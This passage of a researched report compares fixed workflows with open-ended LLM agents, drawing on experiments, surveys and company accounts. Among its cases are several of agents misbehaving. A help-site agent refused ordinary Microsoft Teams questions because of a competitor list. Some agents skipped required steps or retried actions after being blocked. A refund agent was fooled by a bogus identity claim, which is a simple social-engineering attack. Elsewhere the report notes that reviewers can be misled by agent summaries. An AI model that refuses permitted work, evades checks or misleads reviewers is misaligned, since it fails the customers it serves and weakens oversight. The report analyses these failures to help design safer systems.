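It is less clear why the older models did worse, though Yu and colleagues ruled out some explanations. Bookkeeping alone doesn't account for the harm, because the losses were not significant when a model had to do the same bookkeeping with the whole program in view. Hiding the rest of the program doesn't account for it either, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2 percent on banking with the active frame on top and the complete program below, almost the same as with the frame alone. Both weak models could also state correctly where they were in the program when asked. Yu and colleagues conclude that these models can work out the state of the task but don't reliably act on it unprompted, and they recommend testing a model for this before turning on frame-by-frame delivery.

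Another experiment suggests that GPT-4o-mini can handle getting a procedure one step at a time if software chooses the next step. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave the model customer-service procedures either whole or one step at a time. In the stepwise version, software used the result of each tool call to choose the next step, for example by testing whether a loan applicant's risk level was "acceptable". The model could use only the tools for the current step. Its score rose from 0.437 with whole procedures to 0.649 with the stepwise version, on a measure that gives zero to any run with a missing, extra or misplaced tool call.

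All of that gain came from cases where something went wrong. When the customer gave all the necessary details and every tool worked, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.720 with the whole SOP and 0.718 with one step at a time. When a tool failed, it scored 0.326 with the whole SOP and 0.816 with one step at a time. An agent with the whole SOP in its prompt often carried on after the failure, while the step-by-step version halted. Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which runs agents of this design for its clients.

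Handing the choice of branch to another model call had the opposite result. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for simulated conversations about travel bookings, Zoom support and insurance claims. In one condition, the model had the entire flowchart in its prompt. In the other, the LangGraph framework gave it the instructions for one node at a time, and an extra model call chose the next node at each fork. Each figure is the share of 200 conversations that failed:

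| Task | Whole flowchart | One node at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 nodes) | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Zoom support (14 nodes) | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims (55 nodes) | 5.0% | 17.0% |

Wrong turns in the flowchart caused much of the trouble. An agent that misclassified an insurance claim at the start then asked the wrong questions and reached the wrong decision about cover. In other conversations, the agent kept repeating the same steps. When the model was given the whole flowchart, it could usually keep track of its place.

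The failure rates come from a Claude model that read the conversations. When GPT-4.1 rescored them, the whole flowchart still scored higher on task success, accuracy and consistency. But neither judge compared the conversations with a log of tool calls, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the answers were grounded. The cost difference was also the reverse of the one Schabert and Peters found. The whole flowchart cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as node-by-node delivery, because the software sent it with every call.

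These experiments used different models and tasks, so no single cause can explain all the results, but they do fit a pattern. Delivering a procedure piece by piece works best when it has no branches, or when code can pick the branch from a tool's output. It works worst when a model has to pick the branch while seeing only part of the procedure, though strong models can be an exception, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash was.

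### Showing, telling and blocking

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, varied how much control the software had. Their agent worked through a procurement project with a user who asked for steps out of order, cancelled some of them and mentioned others that were already finished. The agent had to carry out each step exactly once unless the user ordered it again. Qwen3-235B, answering without written reasoning, worked under four arrangements:

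- With only the conversation so far, it got 38 percent of the projects entirely right.
- With an accurate checklist of what was done, blocked or cancelled, it got 55 percent right.
- With a direct instruction on each turn, such as that the requested step was already done, it got 84 percent right.
- With the same instruction and software that rejected forbidden actions, it got 98 percent right.

In one conversation where the checklist failed, the user mentioned a finished step without asking for it again. The model acknowledged that the checklist marked the step as done, but then repeated it. Evidently, showing an agent accurate information about a procedure doesn't ensure that the agent acts on it. When the model reasoned before each reply, the gaps narrowed, and blocking no longer did significantly better than instructions.

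Blocking can help, make no difference or do harm. On an airline customer-service test, it raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B from 39 to 54 percent but made no difference to a smaller model that already rarely broke the policy. On another test, the agent had to act when a certain cue appeared in ordinary text, and software had to judge whether the cue had appeared. There, the smaller model did worse with blocking than with the conversation alone. In the refund procedure, blocking should therefore suit the supervisor's approval, which software can look up, better than the decision about a torn jacket.

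*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a language for dividing work between people and agents. The same policy greatly improved results when software carried it out, but gave no improvement when the model received it as text. The policy was a loop that checks each result and retries if it fails, so an ordinary script running the same loop should do just as well.

### A second model that watches the steps

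Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, let the agent choose its own actions and had a separate model, the verifier, track the procedure. Before the experiment, GPT 5.4 turned each company policy into a graph of steps, which the researchers checked by hand. Each time the customer writes, the verifier reads the conversation and the tool results, finds the earliest unmet step, and tells the agent what to do about it. Facts such as eligibility count only if a tool has confirmed them. Ordinary code, rather than the verifier, stores the current position in the graph.

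The test used τ²-bench's tasks from three industries, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. Kang and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The average rose from 42 to 62 percent. Almost all of the improvement came from telecom, which rose from 19 to 61 percent, and airlines, which rose from 46 to 62 percent. Retail only rose from 60 to 61 percent. In telecom, 54 percent of the policy's requirements must be met in a certain order, such as diagnosing a phone fault before suggesting a fix and confirming afterwards that it worked, compared with fewer than 5 percent in the other two industries.

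Kang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The retail and telecom figures here come from smaller sets of 40 tasks:

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Agent with the graph in its prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the policy as text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Verifier with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

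Giving the agent the graph as an advisory procedure helped little and made the retail results much worse. The verifier also helped only a little without the graph. The gain comes from a separate call used only to work out the next step. It can't come from a more capable supervisor, because the verifier and the agent are the same model.

The guided agent also did more of its work in the required order. Two of the researchers wrote a checklist for the telecom tasks that covers identification, diagnosis, consent, the order of repairs and the final check. The agent reached the right outcome and met every item in 56.2 percent of runs with PolicyGuide and 17.5 percent without it. Only 35 percent of the unguided runs that reached the right outcome met the whole checklist. GPT 5.4 too, then, often gets the right result without following the full procedure, as measured by a stricter test than the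 one Schabert and Peters used.

The verifier adds between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation to the agent's own cost and makes conversations take more than five times as long. In 10 of the 18 failures that Kang and colleagues examined, the verifier's output had directed the agent to hand the customer to a person too early.

If the agent tries to change an account before the required steps are complete, PolicyGuide blocks only the first attempt and sends a correction. It allows further attempts until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignored the correction and tried again could still pay the $900.

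### Checks inside the tool

Rules of that kind seem most dependable when they are built into the tool that takes the action. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on banking requests. They ran each model without a procedure, with written procedures in its prompt, and inside a state machine meant to stop it from changing an account before verifying the customer. The state machine lowered the success rate of four of the five models. It also failed to guarantee verification, because the software had to infer which phase the conversation had reached, and a wrong guess let the agent skip verification. When Lim and colleagues moved the same check into the tools that change accounts, unauthorised changes fell to 0 out of 467, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

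The written procedures had little effect on average. They tended to help when the agent had to search for the bank's policies and might miss some, but they tended to make no difference or do slight harm when it already had exactly the right documents. Lim and colleagues infer that a written procedure mainly makes up for information the agent lacks.

A tool can also contain an entire sequence of steps. In *Beyond State Machines*, Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues at Huawei (2026) had agents assign an internet address to a device on a mobile network. The agent received the procedure in its system prompt, fetched it from a server, found it in the request, or called a single tool that carried out all the steps. The single tool was fastest and produced the fewest errors. Most errors came from the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. The larger models usually made the three required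 calls correctly however they received the procedure. None of the steps requires judgement about language, so the agent added nothing by doing them one at a time. A shop could likewise give its refund agent one tool that looks up both the order and the policy.

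## Surveys and interviews with people who run agents

Most of the experiments so far used benchmarks or simulated customers. Surveys and interviews cover agents with real users, and respondents mostly report keeping those agents under tight control. It is harder to tell from their answers whether this control made the agents more reliable.

The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by researchers at Berkeley, two other American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the engineers behind 20 systems, 14 of them in full production and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 systems in production or pilot use. Teams mentioned models including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, all well behind the best models of December 2026.

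### How much freedom the deployed systems have

Sixteen of the 20 systems in the interviews followed preset steps, including one that handles insurance work. Its agent looks up the patient's cover, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. The company fixed the purpose and expected output of each stage, but the model has some freedom within each stage. At the risk stage, for example, it decides whether the case needs a person. The researchers simplified their account to hide the company's identity, so the real workflow may have more steps.

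The other systems vary. Nine of the 20 retrieve documents as they work, and the most elaborate of these pipelines have more than 20 subtasks. In four systems, a planning agent splits each request and sends the parts to specialised agents, so a model partly determines which steps the system takes. Only one system explored without a set path. It ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the company's live systems, and automated tests checked its final output.

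Teams gave practical reasons for limiting their agents. They found that agents were unpredictable when they planned for themselves, and that long runs were slow and expensive. Many also wanted an expert to make the final decision, such as a nurse who checks an insurance request or an engineer who handles an outage. Most teams wrote prompts for standard models instead of training their own, partly because a newly released model can undo the benefit of that training.

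Some teams limited what the agent could access, which restricts what it can do even if it chooses all its own steps. Six of them allowed it only to read data, so it could not make a payment, for example. One such agent investigates technical incidents, writes bug reports and proposes a plan, which human engineers carry out.

### What the step counts measure

The study's best-known figure is that 68 percent of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. It comes from the 60 respondents who answered that question, of whom 28 chose "four or fewer" steps, 13 chose "ten or fewer", 10 chose "tens", and 4 reported no limit. Even if the 60 were a random sample of all deployed agents, the true share could be anywhere from about 56 to 79 percent.

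The wording of the question matters more than the margin of error. Respondents were asked "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required". User input could be an approval or the next message in a chat. If the shop's agent looks up an order and the policy, then asks the customer for a photograph of the torn jacket, it has stopped for user input after a few steps, though nobody at the shop has checked anything. The "user" could also be another program, as it was in 7.5 percent of the deployed systems.

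A short run can also occur without a fixed workflow, although the researchers offer the 68 percent as evidence of static workflows. An open-ended agent that chooses six tool calls for itself and then asks a question would fall into the same group. The 16 cases out of 20 are better evidence about fixed steps, because the interviewers could ask how the system worked.

Some deployed agents evidently also have long advisory procedures. Of the 33 respondents who gave the length of their system prompt, 17 reported fewer than 500 tokens, but four reported more than 10,000, about seven times the average length of an SOP in Amazon's SOP-Bench. The interviews suggest that prompts grow to this size gradually, as teams add policy rules, exceptions and warnings, so nobody may have written the procedure as a whole.

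### Approval points and the quality of review

A fixed workflow makes it clear where a person should approve the work. In the refund program, the supervisor sees the order, the policy and the amount in the same layout each time, and the program waits for the supervisor's answer. Many businesses can accept this delay. Fifteen of the 20 systems in the interviews did not need to respond in real time, and in seven of those a person reviewed the work without much time pressure.

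When an open-ended agent needs approval to use its payment tool, the supervisor sees whatever the agent has collected by then, which may not include the policy.

An approval point shows only that someone had the chance to say no. In the insurance workflow, the agent decides whether a case needs human review, so a reviewer may never see the cases it wrongly lets through. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary can also be misled, as the failed HANDBOOK.md runs showed.

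The approval rate doesn't reveal much either, because a supervisor who approves 98 refunds out of 100 might be carefully checking good proposals or might just be clicking a button. The shop could find out by slipping in some refunds it knows to be wrong and counting how many the supervisor stops. *Measuring Agents in Production* doesn't include such a measurement. It reports that 74 percent of deployed systems rely on human evaluation, but the question covered any method that gives the team confidence in the system's output. The human methods listed include expert review, but also having people attack the system with misleading prompts, which is unrelated to approving refunds.

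The researchers also argue that oversight is easier because 93 percent of deployed agents serve human users. This is more convincing for the 52 percent whose users are employees than for the 40 percent whose users are customers, because a customer may believe an agent that wrongly says the policy doesn't cover a torn jacket.

*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62 percent of IT professionals in one survey use agents to diagnose outages, while 56 percent can't measure the quality of the output. Many companies therefore seem poorly placed to judge their reviewers, because they can't easily tell what share of an agent's errors staff catch if they don't know how often the agent is wrong.

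### When a new model arrives

One interviewed team, whose system assists software developers, reported that newer models can break existing workflows. Its prompts, tests and surrounding code depended on how one model behaved, so the team kept older models running alongside the new ones. This matches the finding from automated workflow search that the best workflow depends on the model.

A later survey suggests that the problem is common. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47 percent of their companies had replaced the model in a live system while keeping the application around it. Of those companies, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent needed more than a month.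 Only 13 percent found the replacement nearly as simple as changing a setting.

The new model did at least as well as the old one in 55 percent of the swaps. In the other 45 percent, performance dropped and the company had to rework the application or go back to the old model.

The survey can't show whether this affects fixed workflows more than open-ended agents, because its questions did not cover which parts the companies had to rework. Open-ended agents also have prompts, tools and tests fitted to one model. The companies may also have spent some of the weeks on careful testing, which a company should do after changing the model in any system that handles money.

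### Newer surveys of human approval

Most surveys since then have asked about approval rather than fixed steps. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025, and 57 percent of respondents had agents in production. It lists human review, at 59.8 percent, as a way of evaluating an agent's output, not as a step that an action has to pass. The sample leans towards small technology firms, since 63 percent of respondents worked in technology and 49 percent at organisations with fewer than 100 people.

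LangChain's figures on records are more useful for judging oversight. Of the respondents with agents in production, 71.5 percent could trace individual steps and tool calls. The rest would struggle to tell whether an agent had skipped a step, whatever their procedure required. (LangChain sells a tracing product, so it has an interest in the subject.)

In December 2025, Nylas, which makes communications software, surveyed people about when agents need human approval. According to PPC Land, 38.1 percent of the 1,026 respondents required a person to approve every action, 52.6 percent required approval for some actions, and 4 percent required none. About 65 percent would let an agent send internal reminders without approval, 49 percent would let it email customers, and 30 percent would let it change system settings.

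The same survey shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". When asked to describe their current use of agents, 58.7 percent of respondents chose systems that execute complex workflows without human intervention, but only 4 percent let agents act without any approval. The two figures give very different pictures of agent use, though respondents could pick several descriptions and some may have had different systems in mind.

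*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 56 percent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some production changes without human review or were building towards it, down from 75 percent in July. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

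The 56 percent combines practice with plans, and it leaves out organisations without autonomous agents. The August answers look like this in full:

| Answer in August 2026 | All 140 respondents | Only those with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some changes without review | 27% | 32% |
| Building towards it within a year | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 35% | 42% |
| Have no autonomous agents | 16% | |
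| Unsure | 2% | 2% |

About a third of the organisations with autonomous agents already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for particular agents or changes that they considered low-risk, and only if the change passed automated tests.

The 19-point drop since July is hard to interpret. The July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so no organisation necessarily changed its mind. Renascence gives July's sample as 108 enterprises, and even if both groups had been random samples, the drop would have a margin of error of at least 12 points either way. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up a larger share of the August group, but this can't account for the whole drop, because the figure among them also fell, from 88 to 61 percent.

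Machine Learning Times reports that in an earlier wave, in June, two-thirds of enterprises allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. The share appears to have risen in July and fallen in August, which makes a steady trend look less likely. If the June figure covered every respondent, the matching August figure is 47 percent, not 56. The June report also refers to deploying "agent changes", which could mean new versions of an agent rather than changes an agent makes. Neither reading covers everyday actions such as paying a refund.

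Companies had reason to be cautious. In August, 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that at least one agent or model feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Thirty percent of Plumb's respondents expected human review to be the reliability investment that would grow most. This was the most common answer, but its lead over monitoring tools was within the margin of error.

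Other surveys from 2026 also find that agents are spreading while people keep some control. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers. Use of agents had risen sharply, but most organisations still limited their autonomy. In *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026), 90 percent of respondents planned to pursue autonomous IT and 77 percent required human approval. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by November, over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87 percent saw a gap in approval and control. These results are compatible, since an agent can act alone on small matters and need approval for large ones.

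In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61 percent of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. But surveys don't all count the same systems as agents. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026 Report*, 51 percent of respondents said they had agents in production, but only 24 percent had systems that met the report's definition of a true agent. Most of the rest were running assistants and workflow-guided systems.

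### Why common practice is weak evidence

In the interviews, 16 of 20 deployed systems followed fixed workflows, but this doesn't show that fixed workflows made them reliable enough to deploy. Suppose 80 companies build fixed workflows, 20 build open-ended agents, and half of each group fail. A survey of the survivors would find 40 workflows and ten open-ended agents. Workflows would make up 80 percent of the deployed systems, as in the interviews, even though they were no more likely to succeed.

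To learn whether workflows help, researchers would need to study failures as well as successes, and there seem to be many failures. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* covers a 2026 survey by the communications company Sinch, in which 74 percent of enterprises had withdrawn agents. Knowing how many of those agents had been following fixed steps would be useful.

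*Measuring Agents in Production* allows a partial comparison between deployed agents and a wider set, because its full survey also includes prototypes and research systems. Agents in the full set could run for more steps than the deployed ones, and the researchers conclude that teams deliberately tighten control for production. That is plausible, but only 29 of the 89 systems in this comparison were outside production and pilots, and some of those were research projects that nobody meant to deploy.

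The choice of tasks may also make workflows look better. Fortune (2025), citing a Harvard Business Review survey, reports that companies tend to keep agents away from customers and critical work. A cautious company might choose both a fixed workflow and an easy task, and the easy task could then account for the good results.

Recruitment adds another bias. The researchers found their first interviewees through their own professional contacts, starting with large technology companies, and later recruited at events for people who build agents. They advertised the survey at similar events, in an online course and on social media. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 had written their own agent software, whereas 61 percent of the survey's deployed systems used an outside framework. The 16-in-20 figure may therefore not hold even for the survey respondents. Every survey question about the systems was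 optional, and only 111 of the 306 respondents stated what stage their system had reached.

The answers are also self-reports by engineers about systems they helped build. About 39 percent of the survey's respondents with deployed agents had compared theirs with ordinary software or human staff, and 83 percent of those preferred the agent. This result doesn't show whether an agent should follow fixed steps. Controlled experiments such as the one by Kumar and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

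The researchers advise readers to treat their figures as qualitative evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews are valuable as such evidence because they record what engineers were worried about when they limited their agents. The team is now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could replace engineers' recollections with logs of what the agents did but will miss the systems that companies abandoned.

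## What companies report from their own systems

Engineers' published accounts of their own systems give more detail than survey answers, which rarely explain why a company tightened or loosened its control of a particular agent. Salesforce, Stripe and Amazon describe adding fixed steps or written procedures, while Anthropic, Vercel and Manus describe removing structure. Each company gains something from publishing its account, such as customers or job applicants. None of them reports running a fixed workflow and an open-ended agent on the same large set of cases.

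### A refund agent that took the customer's word

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform that businesses use to build customer service and sales agents. In early 2025, one of its engineers tested a refund agent by offering "my very valid and very verified email" as proof of identity. Mui reports in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* that the agent accepted this and prepared to issue the refund, although it ran on a frontier model and the trick was simple.

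At the time, Agentforce relied on a model for every decision. Salesforce reports that even a simple exchange took at least three model calls, that identical requests could take different routes, and that agents sometimes sent customers back to steps they had already finished. Agents could also lose track of a task. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui gives the example of a home builder's agent that is helping a customer fill in a form and doesn't return to it after the customer asks about the weather.

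Salesforce responded with Agent Script, a language in which one file contains both code that always runs and instructions that a model interprets. In *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script*, Winkelmeyer (2025) named refunds and loan applications as jobs that need strict, predictable steps. The new system became generally available in February 2026.

Salesforce gives the example of a bank transfer. A variable called `validation_passed` starts as false. Code checks that the customer has supplied both accounts and an amount, compares the amount with the transfer limit, and fetches the balance. If every check succeeds, the variable becomes true. The transfer tool is available to the model only when the variable is true. The tool takes the accounts and the amount from stored variables, not from the model's reading of the conversation. The model asks for missing details and explains any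 refusal.

In the refund procedure, the same arrangement would hide the payment tool until code had confirmed the customer's identity and, for refunds above $200, the supervisor's approval. Unlike in SOP-Agent, code would also check whether the refund exceeds $200.

Developers can still get this wrong. Salesforce warns that one block of code runs again after every tool call, so a payment placed there could go out more than once. Another block, meant for rules that apply after the model replies, doesn't run if the model shows a tool's result directly to the customer. If a developer lets the model set `validation_passed`, the gate depends on the model's judgement again.

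Salesforce publishes no error rates from before and after the change. It cites problems that customers had, and outside reports support some of this evidence. The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* adds that a marketing executive blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, which defends the company, reports that agents at the home-security firm Vivint failed to send satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions. It also reports that models began to omit steps when given more than eight instructions.

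Salesforce denies that it has lost trust in the models. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* quotes the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, who argued that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. Salesforce has a commercial interest in that argument. Its *Winning the Agentic Era* argues that models are not enough and offers Agent Script as part of the remedy. It also mentions a 40 percent increase in resolved cases at the publisher Wiley, but doesn't attribute it to Agent Script.

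### Fixed steps around free ones

The payments company Stripe built coding agents, called minions, for its own engineers. An engineer describes a change in a Slack message, and a minion works unsupervised to produce a pull request (a proposed code change) that is ready for review. Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part account from early 2026, explains that the company's code handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year and contains many in-house libraries that are unfamiliar to language models.

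Each run follows a "blueprint", a workflow that mixes ordinary code with open agent loops:

1. Code fetches documents and tickets that the request links to.
2. An agent makes the change, choosing its own steps.
3. Code runs linters, programs that check for style errors and common mistakes.
4. Code submits the change to Stripe's test system, which runs relevant tests and applies any automatic fixes.
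5. If tests still fail, an agent gets one attempt to repair the change.
6. After a second round of tests, the change goes to a person.

Stripe stops at two rounds because each one costs money and takes time, and the company expects diminishing returns from more. It also limits what a minion can access instead of having it ask for approval along the way. The agent works on an isolated machine with no real customer data and no access to live payment systems, so a mistake does little damage.

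More than 1,300 of these changes enter Stripe's code each week, up from about 1,000 when the first part of the account came out. Engineers evidently accept a lot of the work, but Stripe doesn't report how many runs they discard, or how well a minion would do without a blueprint. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Stripe manager who confirms that people review all the code, though this is still the company's own claim. Stripe doesn't sell minions, but it uses the account to recruit engineers.

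The investor Tomasz Tunguz copied the design after an agent that used a model for everything made confident mistakes. In *Is AI Doing Less & Less?*, Tunguz (2026) reports that ordinary code now runs 65 percent of the steps in the agent's 14 workflows. Four workflows use no model at all. Two, for transforming data and investigating errors, remain open-ended so that the model can explore. Tunguz gives no success rates and suspects the added structure may be temporary.

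Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* (2025) describes a lighter form of control, a format for advisory procedures that began among Amazon's own developers. They had found that open-ended agents behaved inconsistently and that changing a workflow written in code could take hundreds of lines. Each procedure is a text file of steps, with inputs to fill in for each job and the same MUST, SHOULD and MAY keywords that Schabert and Peters used. In one published procedure, for documenting a software project, the agent MUST confirm that the project's folder exists before going on, but nothing outside the model enforces this.

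Amazon's teams use thousands of these SOPs for jobs such as code review and incident response. An employee can describe a job to an AI assistant and get a first draft in minutes, so people who know the work can write the procedure themselves. Amazon credits the format with more consistent results but gives no measurements, and its own SOP-Bench shows that a written procedure doesn't guarantee consistent results. The release also promotes Strands and Kiro, Amazon's tools for building agents and software.

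### Structure that outlived its purpose

Anthropic's accounts start from the idea that a harness contains assumptions about what its model can't do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, tended to finish jobs early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety" and added context resets to the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this in the same harness, so the resets had become useless.

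Anthropic gives no figures for the resets. Opus is also a more expensive model line than Sonnet, so this was not a comparison between a model and its direct successor. A company that kept using Sonnet 4.5 would presumably still need the resets.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also measures the effects of other changes on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Harnesses commonly put every tool result into the model's context in full. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 filter the results first, its score rose from 45.3 to 61.6 percent. Anthropic also tested compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier context to make room. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent regardless of its compaction budget, but with the same setup Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent. Unlike the resets, compaction helped the newer models but not the older one. A company that rejects a feature after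 one test could therefore miss its benefit to later models.

Anthropic sells both the models and Managed Agents, a hosted harness. In *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), Anthropic repeats the story of the resets as a reason to buy the service, saying it will update the harness as its models change.

Manus sells a general-purpose agent that runs on other companies' models. Ji (2025) reported in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that Manus had rebuilt its harness four times by July 2025, and that a typical job took about 50 tool calls. To stay on course, the agent kept a to-do list in a file and constantly rewrote it. Each rewrite put the plan back at the end of the context, where the model was more likely to take account of it.

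By December this technique looked wasteful. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Schmid, 2025), a summary of a later talk by Manus's co-founder Ji, reports that rewriting the list had used about 30 percent of the agent's tokens and that a separate planning agent had replaced it. Manus still planned its jobs but no longer needed to repeat the plan so often. Schmid says the company's biggest recent gains came from removing things, including complicated tool definitions and agents that managed other agents. *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus* (Zhang) records Ji as saying that the model now had a small, fixed set of basic functions, and that nobody could tell how long the design would last.

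Manus kept some of its controls. Ji's July account describes a state machine that determines which tools the model can choose at each point. When a user sends a new message, for example, the agent must reply before acting. The tool descriptions stay in the prompt, but software prevents the model from generating the names of forbidden tools. Deleting the descriptions would have changed the start of the prompt and prevented caching, and cached text costs a tenth as much as new text.

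Manus reports no success rates for any of these versions. It also has a reason to favour a light harness, because it wants its product to improve whenever someone else releases a better model.

### Seventeen tools or two

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells tools for building AI applications, reports removing structure from d0, its internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, published in December 2025, describes an early version with 17 tools for jobs such as searching the data catalogue, planning the analysis and checking a query's syntax. Engineers also wrote elaborate prompts and rules for selecting what the model could see, and had to readjust them with every model update. They replaced nearly all of this with two tools, one for running commands that read files and one for running database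 queries.

Both versions used Claude Opus 4.5. The old version succeeded on four of five test queries, and the new one succeeded on all five. Average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds, and average token use fell from about 102,000 to 61,000.

Five queries are too few to establish a rise from 80 to 100 percent. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would get all five right about a third of the time. One query may also account for more than half of the average time saved. The old version spent 724 seconds on it and failed, while the new one succeeded in 141 seconds. It's unclear whether the averages include this query, because the old version took 100 steps on it, too many for the reported average of about 12.

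In the old d0, the model already chose among its 17 tools in a loop rather than following a fixed workflow. Vercel therefore mostly removed help with reasoning, and its result provides little evidence about enforcing an order of steps.

Other developers have found that agents can manage with fewer tools. GitHub cut the default tools in its Copilot assistant from 40 to 13 and reports higher success rates on coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid (2026) describes removing every tool except a command line and a media viewer from a coding harness, and reports that task completion stayed in the same range.

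Vercel attributes much of d0's improvement to its data files, which already clearly defined each measure and how the tables fit together. It warns that an agent with direct access to badly organised data would only produce bad queries faster. The new agent therefore still depends on written guidance, but the guidance describes the data instead of the steps. The new d0 also runs on several Vercel products, which the company has an interest in promoting.

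### Whether the task explains the opposite advice

The companies may disagree because their agents do different work. Fixed steps ought to suit work that is repetitive, regulated and hard to verify, and freedom ought to suit varied work with quick feedback. The table sorts the six accounts roughly on that basis:

| Company | Work | How mistakes come to light | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | The same few transactions, many times | Often after money has moved | Added enforced checks |
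| Stripe | Varied changes to code | Linters, tests, then a reviewer | Put fixed steps around an agent |
| Amazon | Recurring jobs on varied material | Depends on the job | Added advisory procedures |
| Anthropic | Long, varied tasks | Known answers, in its published tests | Removed context resets |
| Vercel | Varied questions about data | At once if a query fails, perhaps never if it returns a wrong number | Removed most tools |
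| Manus | Almost anything a user asks for | Depends on the job | Removed tools and a to-do list |

Salesforce and Manus fit the explanation well. A bank transfer has to pass the same checks every time, and the bank may have to prove later that it did them. Nobody could write a workflow for every job Manus's users give it.

Stripe fits less well, because its engineers request all kinds of changes and have more than three million tests to check them with. However, its blueprint leaves the varied part of the job to an agent and prescribes mainly the checks around it, much as loop specifications for coding agents do. Vercel is a harder case because it gave its agent, d0, more freedom on work that can be hard to verify. If d0 counted cancelled orders as revenue, it would return a believable number, and the employee who asked might have no easy way to spot the error.

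The companies also started from opposite extremes. Salesforce had let a model decide everything, and Vercel had surrounded its model with tools and rules, so each could improve by moving towards the middle. The companies' advice also matches their products. Salesforce sells a scripting language and Anthropic sells models, so neither has much reason to publish a case where the other's approach worked better.

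Salesforce itself provides the best evidence that the type of work is only part of the explanation. The company gave the customer-service agent on its help site a list of competitors not to discuss. When customers asked how to connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce, the agent refused because Microsoft was on the list. Salesforce replaced the list with an instruction to act in the best interests of the company and its customers. It concluded that agents perform best when people tell them what to achieve and let them choose the method.

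At around the same time, Salesforce was preparing to script the steps of a refund on the same customer-service platform. The two decisions are consistent because the rules had different purposes. The list was a crude way of getting the agent to use good judgement about competitors, and a general instruction did that better. The help-site agent handled more than 1.5 million requests in a year, but Salesforce doesn't report how much the new instruction helped. A refund involves an identity check, which has a definite answer that the company needs before it pays.

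### Compensating steps and required steps

Some steps compensate for a weakness in the model, such as the context resets, Manus's to-do list and Vercel's tool for finding tables. Each of these became unnecessary or wasteful as models or designs improved, as Sutton's bitter lesson predicts. Other steps, such as the supervisor's approval, carry out a law, a contract or a business decision, and are required whatever the model can do. To tell the two kinds apart, a company can ask whether it would still want the step if the model never made mistakes.

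Some steps serve both purposes. Salesforce's customers need proof of identity before a refund whichever model they use. Moving the check into code compensated for a model that accepted a bad proof, which a model from late 2026 might reject. But moving the check back to the model would gain little, because code can look up an identity with little computation and leave a clear record. Mui recommends asking how much "subjectiveness" a step can tolerate, which is none for confirming the customer's identity and a good deal for asking for the order number in a friendly way.

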